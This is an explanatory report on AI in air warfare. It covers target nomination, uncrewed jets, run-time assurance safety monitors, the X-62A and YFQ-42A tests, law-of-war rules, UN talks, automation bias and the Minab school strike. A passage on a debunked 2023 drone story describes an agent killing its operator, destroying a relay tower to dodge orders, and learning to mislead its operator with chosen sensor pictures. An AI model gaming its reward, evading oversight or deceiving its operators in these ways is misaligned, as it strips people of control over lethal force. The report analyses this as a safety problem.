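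A longer list may also contain worse targets. Planners generally take the best-supported ones first, so as the list grows they reach places they know less about. Faster software doesn't improve old information. A quicker search would only have retrieved the outdated listing for the school in Minab sooner. More nominations help when there are idle bombers, enough bombs and good evidence for targets that staff haven't had time to process. Otherwise the extra nominations sit in a queue or replace better ones.

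### Harder turns, less work and more aircraft

Supporters also point out that an uncrewed jet can turn harder than a person can stand. A trained pilot in a pressure suit can tolerate about 9 g, or nine times normal weight, for a short time. At 300 metres per second, a level turn has a radius of about 1,030 metres at 9 g and about 770 metres at 12 g. The tighter turn would be a considerable advantage in a gun fight.

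Removing the pilot provides this advantage only if engineers also strengthen the aircraft, which usually makes it heavier. The X-62A's F-16 structure still limited its agents. Stillion argues that designing for high manoeuvrability leaves less room for large sensors, fuel and weapons, which matter more at long range. Even at short range, modern heat-seeking missiles can turn towards a target behind the aircraft that fires them. He expects evenly matched opponents to shoot each other down about equally often, however tightly they turn.

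The evidence on workload is thinner. Air Force researchers collected workload data during DASH-2, and the leader of a later experiment said that good software can "free up an operator's cognitive resources", but the published accounts contain no measurements to support her claim. Software also changes the work as it reduces it, because someone who used to write one plan now has to check several. Automation can add work too, as the tablet for commanding a drone did for the F-22 pilot.

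The argument for cheaper aircraft depends more on numbers than on fast decisions. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that, when every aircraft can attack any other, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. If an air force can buy 30 uncrewed jets for the price of 10 crewed fighters, buying the jets makes it stronger if each is more than one-ninth as effective as a fighter. AI makes such a fleet practical because it removes the need for 30 remote pilots.

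Lanchester's assumption often fails in long-range combat. If the enemy can detect and shoot from further away, most of the 30 jets may never get a shot. If the battle divides into separate duels, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and each jet has to be at least one-third as effective as an enemy jet. Cheap aircraft also carry fewer missiles. An F-22 can hold eight air-to-air missiles internally, while three YFQ-44As with one missile under each wing would carry only six in total.

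Three jets are still harder to destroy than one, and they can spread out to search a wider area. Whether they are a better purchase depends on their total cost, including maintenance, missiles and software. Outsiders can't yet calculate that without the contract prices.

### Too fast to stop?

Fast computation could be dangerous even for the faster side. For example, two patrols of uncrewed jets from rival countries might be flying 80 kilometres apart over a disputed sea. Even if both sides' programs follow their rules exactly, one jet's software could misclassify a turn as the start of an attack and fire. The other side's software would detect the launch and fire back within a second. The first missile would take 80 seconds to arrive, and a controller might need 30 seconds to realise that something had gone wrong. By then each side could see missiles coming from the other, and neither could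 easily tell a mistake from an attack.

Some analysts call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A five-second pause in trading on one futures market gave prices time to steady, but no outside body can pause the fighting between two hostile air forces in the same way.

The simplest response is to require a person's approval for every shot, as the US Air Force promises for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In the example above, the second side would then have about a minute to decide whether to fire back. It might lose the jet by waiting, but a commander can accept that risk more easily when no pilot is aboard. But an enemy may also feel freer to shoot at an aircraft with nobody in it. And if one side fires automatically, the other will be tempted to do the same.

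Another reply is that a clash need not become a war. Missiles arrive in seconds or minutes, but governments usually take hours or days to decide on the next step, and they can use that time to stop. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan lasted 88 hours. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, as quoted by The Wire, called it the most significant "if restrained" escalation between the two nuclear-armed countries in decades. The case is encouraging, but the fighters had pilots, so it is weak evidence of what automated forces would do.

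Supporters can also argue that faster software gives people more time to think. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, a commander could spend the other 18 asking whether the attack is a good idea. A Canadian officer in DASH-3 hoped that the tools would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". This works only if commanders use the saved time to think. In MASH, the captain's team used the saved time to complete four or five more tasks.

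## What stops an AI pilot from crashing or breaking flight rules?

The main protection is run-time assurance, a separate and simpler system that overrides the AI agent when it is about to break a safety limit. In test flights, safety pilots can also switch the agent off. Developers train agents to avoid the ground and other aircraft, mostly through the reward, but this doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave well in every situation the jet will meet. Nobody can yet prove in advance that a trained agent is safe, so engineers limit what it can do.

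### Why inspectors can't approve a learned pilot

Before an aircraft enters routine service, an authority has to certify that it meets a set of standards. For ordinary flight software, engineers write down each requirement, show which lines of code carry it out and test those lines. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains why machine learning fits this process badly. The main aviation standards, DO-178C for software and ARP4754A for aircraft systems, call for developers to document and complete their work in fixed phases, but machine-learning teams keep retraining their models on new data.

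Reading the code doesn't help much either. In a simple autopilot, an inspector can find the line that makes the aircraft climb when it drops below 1,000 feet, but a neural network doesn't store such a rule in any single number.

Engineers cannot test every case. Suppose 15 numbers describe a dogfight and engineers try ten values of each. That makes a million billion combinations, and a computer checking a million every second would need about 32 years. Even then, if the tests cover altitudes up to 50,000 feet, the tested altitudes would be about 5,000 feet apart, and the agent could fly well at two neighbouring ones but badly between them.

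Proving an AI pilot safe through flight testing alone would take even longer. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent meets this standard, testers would need to fly about 3 billion hours without a failure. The 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the US Air Force wants, each flying 300 hours a year, would take 10,000 years to do this. Air forces accept more risk than airlines do, but even a standard a thousand times looser would take the fleet ten years, and testers would have to start again if the agent were retrained.

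In April 2024, Colonel James Valpiani, who then ran the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no pathway to certify an aircraft under machine-learning control (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*). Regulators have made some progress since. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, cites guidance from European and American civil regulators, but lists a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review which found that no single method is enough at every level of risk. Mathematical proof, in-flight monitoring and limits built into the system's design each cover only part of what a certifier needs.

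### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance avoids much of this problem because engineers verify the system that checks the agent, which is far simpler than the agent itself. The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The agent sends a command, such as a steep dive to the left.
2. A monitor takes the jet's position, speed and attitude and predicts its path over the next few seconds, including the path it would follow if it had to escape.
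3. The monitor compares the predicted path with the limits, which might include the ground, the edge of the test range and the strength of the airframe.
4. If the jet would still have a safe way out, the command goes through unchanged.
5. Otherwise, the system replaces the command with an escape manoeuvre, or changes it just enough to keep a way out open.
6. When the danger has passed, the agent gets full control back.

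In the Simplex architecture, a safety system switches control from the AI agent to a backup controller. This design is easier to verify than one that makes the smallest safe change to the agent's actions, but each switch interrupts the agent. Making only the smallest safe change lets the agent keep fighting close to the safety limit.

The monitor has to predict because a jet can be within every limit when it is already too late to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't stop in time. The system therefore needs to keep the aircraft inside a smaller set of situations from which it can still recover.

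The checking system doesn't depend on why the agent chose a manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace or retrain the agent without verifying the checking system again. They add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a controller, but engineers still need some confidence in it to begin with.

### When must the jet pull up?

Suppose a jet is descending at 150 metres per second towards flat ground. It can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², roughly a 5 g pull minus gravity. The controls take 0.5 seconds to respond, and engineers want the jet to stay at least 150 metres above the ground.

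During the delay, the jet falls 75 metres (150 × 0.5). Stopping the descent then takes about 281 metres (150² ÷ (2 × 40)). With the 150-metre margin, the recovery must begin at about 506 metres. If the agent is still diving at that height, the system has to take over.

| Change to the example | Fall during the delay | Fall during the pull-up | Margin | Recovery begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 m | 281 m | 150 m | 506 m |
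| Controls take 1 second to respond | 150 m | 281 m | 150 m | 581 m |
| Pull-up of only 30 m/s² | 75 m | 375 m | 150 m | 600 m |
| Descent at 300 m/s | 150 m | 1,125 m | 150 m | 1,425 m |

Doubling the rate of descent quadruples the height lost in the pull-up, so recovery from a fast dive must begin much earlier. The calculation also depends on correct data about the aircraft. If the jet is heavier than the figure in the software and can pull up at only 30 m/s², a recovery that begins at 506 metres will bottom out at 56 metres. At only 20 m/s², the jet will hit the ground even though the software worked as designed.

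A real system must also handle uneven ground and a jet that may be upside down when the recovery starts.

### Correcting the agent gradually

Switching to a full pull-up at 506 metres is abrupt, and it gives the agent no chance to continue a safe part of its manoeuvre. To correct the agent gradually, engineers define a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in any situation x. The jet is safe while h is zero or more. In the example, h can be the jet's height minus the height it needs for a recovery. At 800 metres, h is therefore 294 metres. The system then enforces the barrier condition:

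dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing, and α (alpha) is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it may do so, and at zero it must not shrink at all. A jet that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition will stay there.

With α set to 1 per second, a jet with a margin of 294 metres may lose up to 294 metres of margin each second. It is losing only 150, so the system does nothing. If the jet descends to 600 metres, its margin is down to 94 metres but still shrinking by 150 metres a second. That exceeds the new limit of 94 metres a second, so the system must order a pull-up. A net acceleration of about 13 m/s², a third of the maximum, is enough at that moment because slowing the descent also reduces the height needed to recover.

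In this example, the corrections start at 656 metres. A smaller α would start them higher and make them gentler, but would also keep the agent out of low-altitude manoeuvres it could have flown safely.

The safety software that researchers tested on the X-62A in September 2024 was based on this theory. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes how the software mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Far from any limit, the pilot had full control. As the margin shrank, the backup's share grew, and it would have reached 100 per cent at the edge of the safe set. The human pilot tried to fly through a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and the software kept the jet between them.

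The researchers count all 14 test points as successes. The jet exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's simplified model. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. Small overshoots like these would matter more close to a mountain or another jet than with a wide margin. The software didn't yet handle nearby aircraft, which the researchers list as future work.

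The flights didn't test the software on an AI agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation of the X-62A, in which researchers placed a related system over a neural network that had learned to fly through reinforcement learning. The system kept the jet within its limits only after the researchers tuned it. The mathematical guarantee applies to the simplified aircraft in the equations, so engineers still have to test how well it holds for a real one.

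### Auto GCAS

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from jets with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Defense News describes the system as automation that follows known rules, unlike the learned agents on the X-62A.

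In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. During the drop, the jet lost an average of at least 275 metres a second. Under the simplified formula above, recovery at that rate would start at about 1,230 metres (4,000 feet).

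Published totals of such rescues differ slightly. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the manufacturer officially credits it with saving 11 pilots in F-16s and one in an F-22. None of these counts has a recent date, and parts of Lockheed's page are from about 2019, so the total by late 2026 may well be higher.

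Flying an undamaged jet into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those. If so, a fully equipped fleet would avoid almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL helped develop the system, but the known rescues make a large benefit credible. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in development tests without a failure. That record is strong, but it alone can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 560.

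Popular Science cites Air Force figures that put Auto GCAS on all active F-22s, nearly all of the service's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy is only now about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Auto GCAS has limits that would also affect an AI pilot. According to AFRL, the F-35's version relies on satellite navigation and a terrain database. An enemy can jam satellite signals, and the database can't show very recent obstacles, such as a newly erected crane. The system also prevents only collisions with the ground. Lockheed and the Air Force have developed a companion system to prevent mid-air collisions, but avoiding another aircraft is harder because it moves and because an AI pilot in a dogfight is supposed to get close to it.

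False alarms are also a serious problem. A pilot flying low to hide from radar doesn't want the jet to climb into view when there is no danger. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, and they may start doing so routinely if it interferes too often. Engineers therefore design the system to pull up only at the last moment, which leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft model. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) reports a simulation in which barrier functions avoided the ground in 99.88 per cent of cases without any unnecessary activations. The jet still crashed in about one in 800 dangerous cases, and real flight adds errors that a simulation may omit.

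### Training rules on the X-62A

Mock dogfights have rules that keep pilots alive, such as a minimum height and a minimum distance between aircraft. The agents that beat human pilots in simulation had not yet learned these rules, according to Defense News. The team added rules to the agents' software before and during the live flights. Johns Hopkins APL built the framework that connects each agent to the jet. APL also put the training rules in the framework and monitored them in software.

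Shield AI lists two of the limits, a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Breaking either was grounds for a "knock-it-off", the call that ends a mock fight. The company describes its goal as "near-zero" safety violations.

The X-62A also has an older safety system, which engineers proved in the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He said the team left the system unchanged for the AI flights, which let it rate each test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.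 AFRL says the safety trips let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the 2023 dogfights. They monitored its systems, switched between agents to compare them and stood ready to take over. Quick reactions alone could not have prevented every collision. Jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour would cover the 1,000 feet of minimum separation in less than 0.6 seconds, and a person needs almost half of that to react. Safety pilots have to recognise a dangerous approach before the jets get that close, which is difficult when an agent flies in ways that a person wouldn't. The tests built up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, which gave the pilots time to learn how the agents behaved.

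Valpiani reported that the agents had broken none of the training rules, and he credited the jet's "unique safety features" with letting the team take more technical risk, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. The lack of violations is good evidence that the combination of agents, software limits and cautious testing worked. It is weaker evidence about the agents themselves, because the Air Force hasn't published how often the other protections activated. Kohler reported that the safety pilots never used their switch, but a safety trip disconnects the agent automatically, so an agent could have come close to a limit and been disconnected without a pilot touching the switch or anyone recording a violation.

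The number of flights is also small. An agent that broke a rule on one flight in ten would have about an 11 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without a violation. Even if the software had stayed the same throughout, 21 flights couldn't rule out a violation on one flight in eight, and engineers kept changing the software. If all 21 flights came before the dogfights, as some accounts say, the number of flights behind the claim is unknown.

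Human pilots aren't perfectly safe either. Valpiani cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Neither he nor the Air Force gave a rate of rule violations for human pilots in similar fights, so there is no way to tell whether the agents were safer.

The Air Force has since used the X-62A to test "enhanced safety rules" with an agent from an unnamed company. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* gives the project's name, HAVE HOLIDAYS, but no results.

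### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed wingman prototype, crashed shortly after take-off from its manufacturer's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers corrected the software, and YFQ-42A flights resumed on 20 May.

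An autopilot uses an aircraft's weight to calculate how much lift the aircraft needs, and its centre of gravity to calculate how strongly the aircraft will respond to the controls. If the centre of gravity is further back than the value the software uses, a small command can raise the nose much too far. Just after take-off, the aircraft is slow and has little height in which to recover. General Atomics hasn't published which way the error went, how it arose or why ground tests missed it.

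The published cause of the YFQ-42A crash lies in flight autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* distinguishes the autopilot from the mission software, or "AI pilot". The crash is therefore not evidence that tactical AI is either safe or unsafe, since the aircraft crashed before it had any tactical work to do.

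The crash exposes a weakness in using simpler software to protect a complicated agent. If the monitor, the backup manoeuvre and the autopilot all use the same wrong weight, they may all fail together. Every aircraft with identical software also has the same fault, so adding more copies gives no protection. *GURU* describes the nuclear industry's usual defence, which is to build the backup to a different design. On an aircraft, the backup could estimate the weight from the jet's acceleration on the runway and abort the takeoff if the estimate disagrees with the stored figure.

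The Air Force and General Atomics investigated the crash together, and both want the programme to succeed, so an independent report would be more credible. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the service prefers to accept risk in testing rather than in operations. That argument is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft flying over a desert, but it will be less convincing when uncrewed jets fly a few hundred metres from crewed fighters.

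### The drone that "killed" its operator

A widely repeated 2023 story about an AI drone attacking its own operator in a US Air Force simulation was false. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the service's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, and the society published a summary that read like an account of a real test. He later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment. He said the Air Force had never run such a simulation, and the service also denied running one.

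In Hamilton's story, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. The drone killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

The problem behind the story is real, because the score that engineers write may differ from what they want. Suppose each site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. An agent that obeys scores 70 points, while one that can kill the operator without penalty scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that score to 50, so obeying now scores higher. But the agent can still score 100 by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders. Engineers can add a penalty for that too, but they have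 to think of every such route before the agent finds it.

Part of the solution is to stop relying on the score. In the story, the drone could attack unless someone told it to stop. If the weapon stayed locked until a person approved each shot, destroying the tower would leave the drone with no approvals and no points. Separate software can enforce this lock, much as Auto GCAS enforces a minimum height, because it is easy to check whether an approval has arrived.

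A rule against misleading the operator is much harder to enforce than a minimum altitude, because engineers can't measure deception the way they measure a jet's height above the ground. If an agent earns points only for approved attacks and also chooses which sensor pictures the operator sees, training could reward it for choosing pictures that make doubtful targets look convincing. The operator would then approve the wrong shots, even though the lock still worked as designed.

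## Can people still control targeting at machine speed?

People can check targets at the pace of recent air campaigns if they have a large staff and start early. They also need evidence from outside the target list, because a reviewer who only confirms that a site is on the list will miss every mistake in it. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, the US military hit a school that had remained on its list of military sites after earlier reviews.

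### What the law of war requires

The law of war doesn't set a minimum time for deciding on an attack, and its main rules are older than military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that customary law requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Even a strike on a military target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate to the expected military gain. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as choosing a smaller bomb or attacking when a building is empty.

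Much depends on the word "feasible", which governments generally take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A pilot under fire can check less than a planner with two weeks to prepare, and the law allows for that.

The law is less clear on how far a military can use time pressure it created itself to justify checking targets less thoroughly. Suppose a staff can properly check 200 targets a day and a commander orders attacks on 1,000 on the first day. If the enemy is about to launch missiles from all 1,000 sites, the commander may have no alternative. If the commander only wants a more powerful opening attack, a lawyer could argue that attacking fewer targets that day was feasible. Software can also make the duty to check targets stricter, because a military can hardly call a check infeasible when a program can do it in a second.

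### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that no single level suited every weapon. With a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, the judgment may be deciding when to switch it on.

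The 2023 version of the directive also requires senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Maven appears to fall outside this process because it proposes targets but doesn't fire at them.

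The wording may soon change. In a memo on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's growing abilities, according to WTOP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He also told the Pentagon to adopt AI that respects the chain of command. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the memo calls for reliable and controllable systems and replaces the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI.

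The Pentagon had already revised its targeting guidance in April. NDTV reports that the new text says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's expert group agreed in September on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide its legal form. The 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what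 to do next.

Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) and says a binding treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Having a text to write is progress, but the group could spend two years on one that isn't binding.

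Counts of support for a treaty vary. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure from midway through the Geneva conference. Both counts can be right, because the General Assembly has more members than the convention and an "instrument" need not be binding. Neither majority is enough for an agreement, because the convention works by consensus and a few governments can block one.

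A treaty might also not cover much of the AI in air warfare. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. An uncrewed wingman that fires only on a pilot's order would therefore probably not count as an autonomous weapon. The same jet probably would count if it had lost its radio link and had instructions to shoot down any hostile aircraft in an area.

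Prompt Media warns against confusing autonomous weapons with Lavender and The Gospel, programs that Israel reportedly used to draw up target lists in Gaza. The same distinction applies to Maven. A ban on all autonomous weapons would not prevent governments from sending bombers to attack targets that an algorithm had found.

### Nuclear weapons

Some bombers carry nuclear weapons, and governments have made narrower promises about those. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

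The 2022 promise is broader because it covers the information leaders receive as well as the decision itself. A president who decides alone but relies on a machine's false warning is in control only in a limited sense. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge a satellite system's report of American missiles, and he correctly decided it was a false alarm.

Both promises are political statements without inspections, and outsiders can't check what software a nuclear command uses. Unlike ballistic missiles, bombers take hours to reach their targets, and commanders can recall them if a warning turns out to be wrong.

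### Minutes per target

Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A single reviewer working without a break would have had at most 86 seconds for each. More reviewers or an earlier start would have allowed a much more reasonable amount of time per target.

| Who reviews 1,000 targets | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
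| 10 teams, around the clock for one day | 14 minutes |
| 50 teams, around the clock for one day | 72 minutes |
| 10 teams, ten hours a day for the two weeks before | 84 minutes |

Staff can prepare most of an opening attack beforehand, and a fixed site that they checked properly days earlier is usually still a valid target, so the pace of the strikes doesn't prove that reviewers rushed. Preparation helps less later in a war, when more of the targets are vehicles that someone found an hour earlier.

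A senior commander who has to approve every target is still a single reviewer, however many teams work below. At 86 seconds each, approving 1,000 targets would take about 24 hours. Commanders can delegate the decision or approve targets in batches, but then the teams below make the real judgment about each building, and the final approval adds little.

If a proper check of recent pictures, public maps and the no-strike list took 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours of work, which 42 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. That is few people for a military about to fly hundreds of aircraft.

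The Pentagon had been cutting the staff who did similar work. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the department's units for reducing civilian harm, and that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. At 20 minutes per target and ten hours a day, ten people could check 1,000 targets in just over three days, while one person would need about 33 days.

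### Trusting the machine

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question what they see. Automation bias can lead them to accept a wrong label, such as a yellow box around a quarry, or to miss a problem the software did not flag.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. The students were not professionals and no lives were at stake, but the large gap suggests that an aid can make people worse at noticing the events it misses.

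In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft. Some received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

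If the same pattern holds among targeting staff, a short introductory course could make them more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what members of the public already knew and did not train them. Trained staff should know more about aircraft, but they work under time pressure and have superiors waiting for an answer.

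Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem of wrong targets if they all depend on the same information. Suppose each of five reviewers misses one wrong target in five. A wrong target would get past all five about once in 3,000 times if their mistakes were independent, but every time if they all checked it against the same outdated database.

### The Patriot shootdowns

A human operator may add little when the software is wrong and time is short, as happened with the Patriot air-defence system in 2003. Patriots detect incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fire missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, American batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three people aboard the two aircraft. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

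In the first case, the Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait when the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried the jet's identification transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether they were under attack. British investigators later found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. In the second case, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

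The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. Such a design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people can't respond to every threat in time. But Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in the whole war, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With far more friendly aircraft than missiles in the air, even a low error rate was likely to produce some false alarms.

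The crew in the first case had the authority to hold fire, so a person was formally in control. But they had no second source they could have used to find out within a minute that the "missile" was a jet. The board recommended more operator involvement, which can help only if operators have the means and the time to disagree with the system.

### The school in Minab

On Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Navies launch these cruise missiles from ships and submarines, so no bomber was involved, but the case is relevant to bombers because their targets go through the same kind of review.

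The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities said in March that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Iranian totals may include people who died later, or the sources may have counted differently, but no published account reconciles them.

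The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite pictures show the school and the base in one compound in 2013. By about 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The US target database still listed the site as military.

One American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its entry. Engineers built the database in the 1980s, and it still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

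The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the pitch and the playground had appeared, and anyone who examined it closely might have seen the mistake.

In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that this left less time to finalise targets. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The civilian-harm teams did not review it. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error. Commanders can also order vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether they did so here, although a former senior official said skipping it on the first day of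 a campaign would be unthinkable.

The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence. The prompts were built into the Pentagon's target-development software. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

The Pentagon hasn't published its findings. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to software, other offices or political leaders.

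UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. They found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes their report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times the United States does not target civilians.

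### What AI contributed

The wrong label was in the database years before the war, so AI did not create the mistake. Staff working by hand could have copied the label onto a target list.

Maven's role came later. According to officials involved in the inquiry, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the officials are right, these personnel took the lack of an alarm to mean that all was well, as the students with the flight simulator did. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

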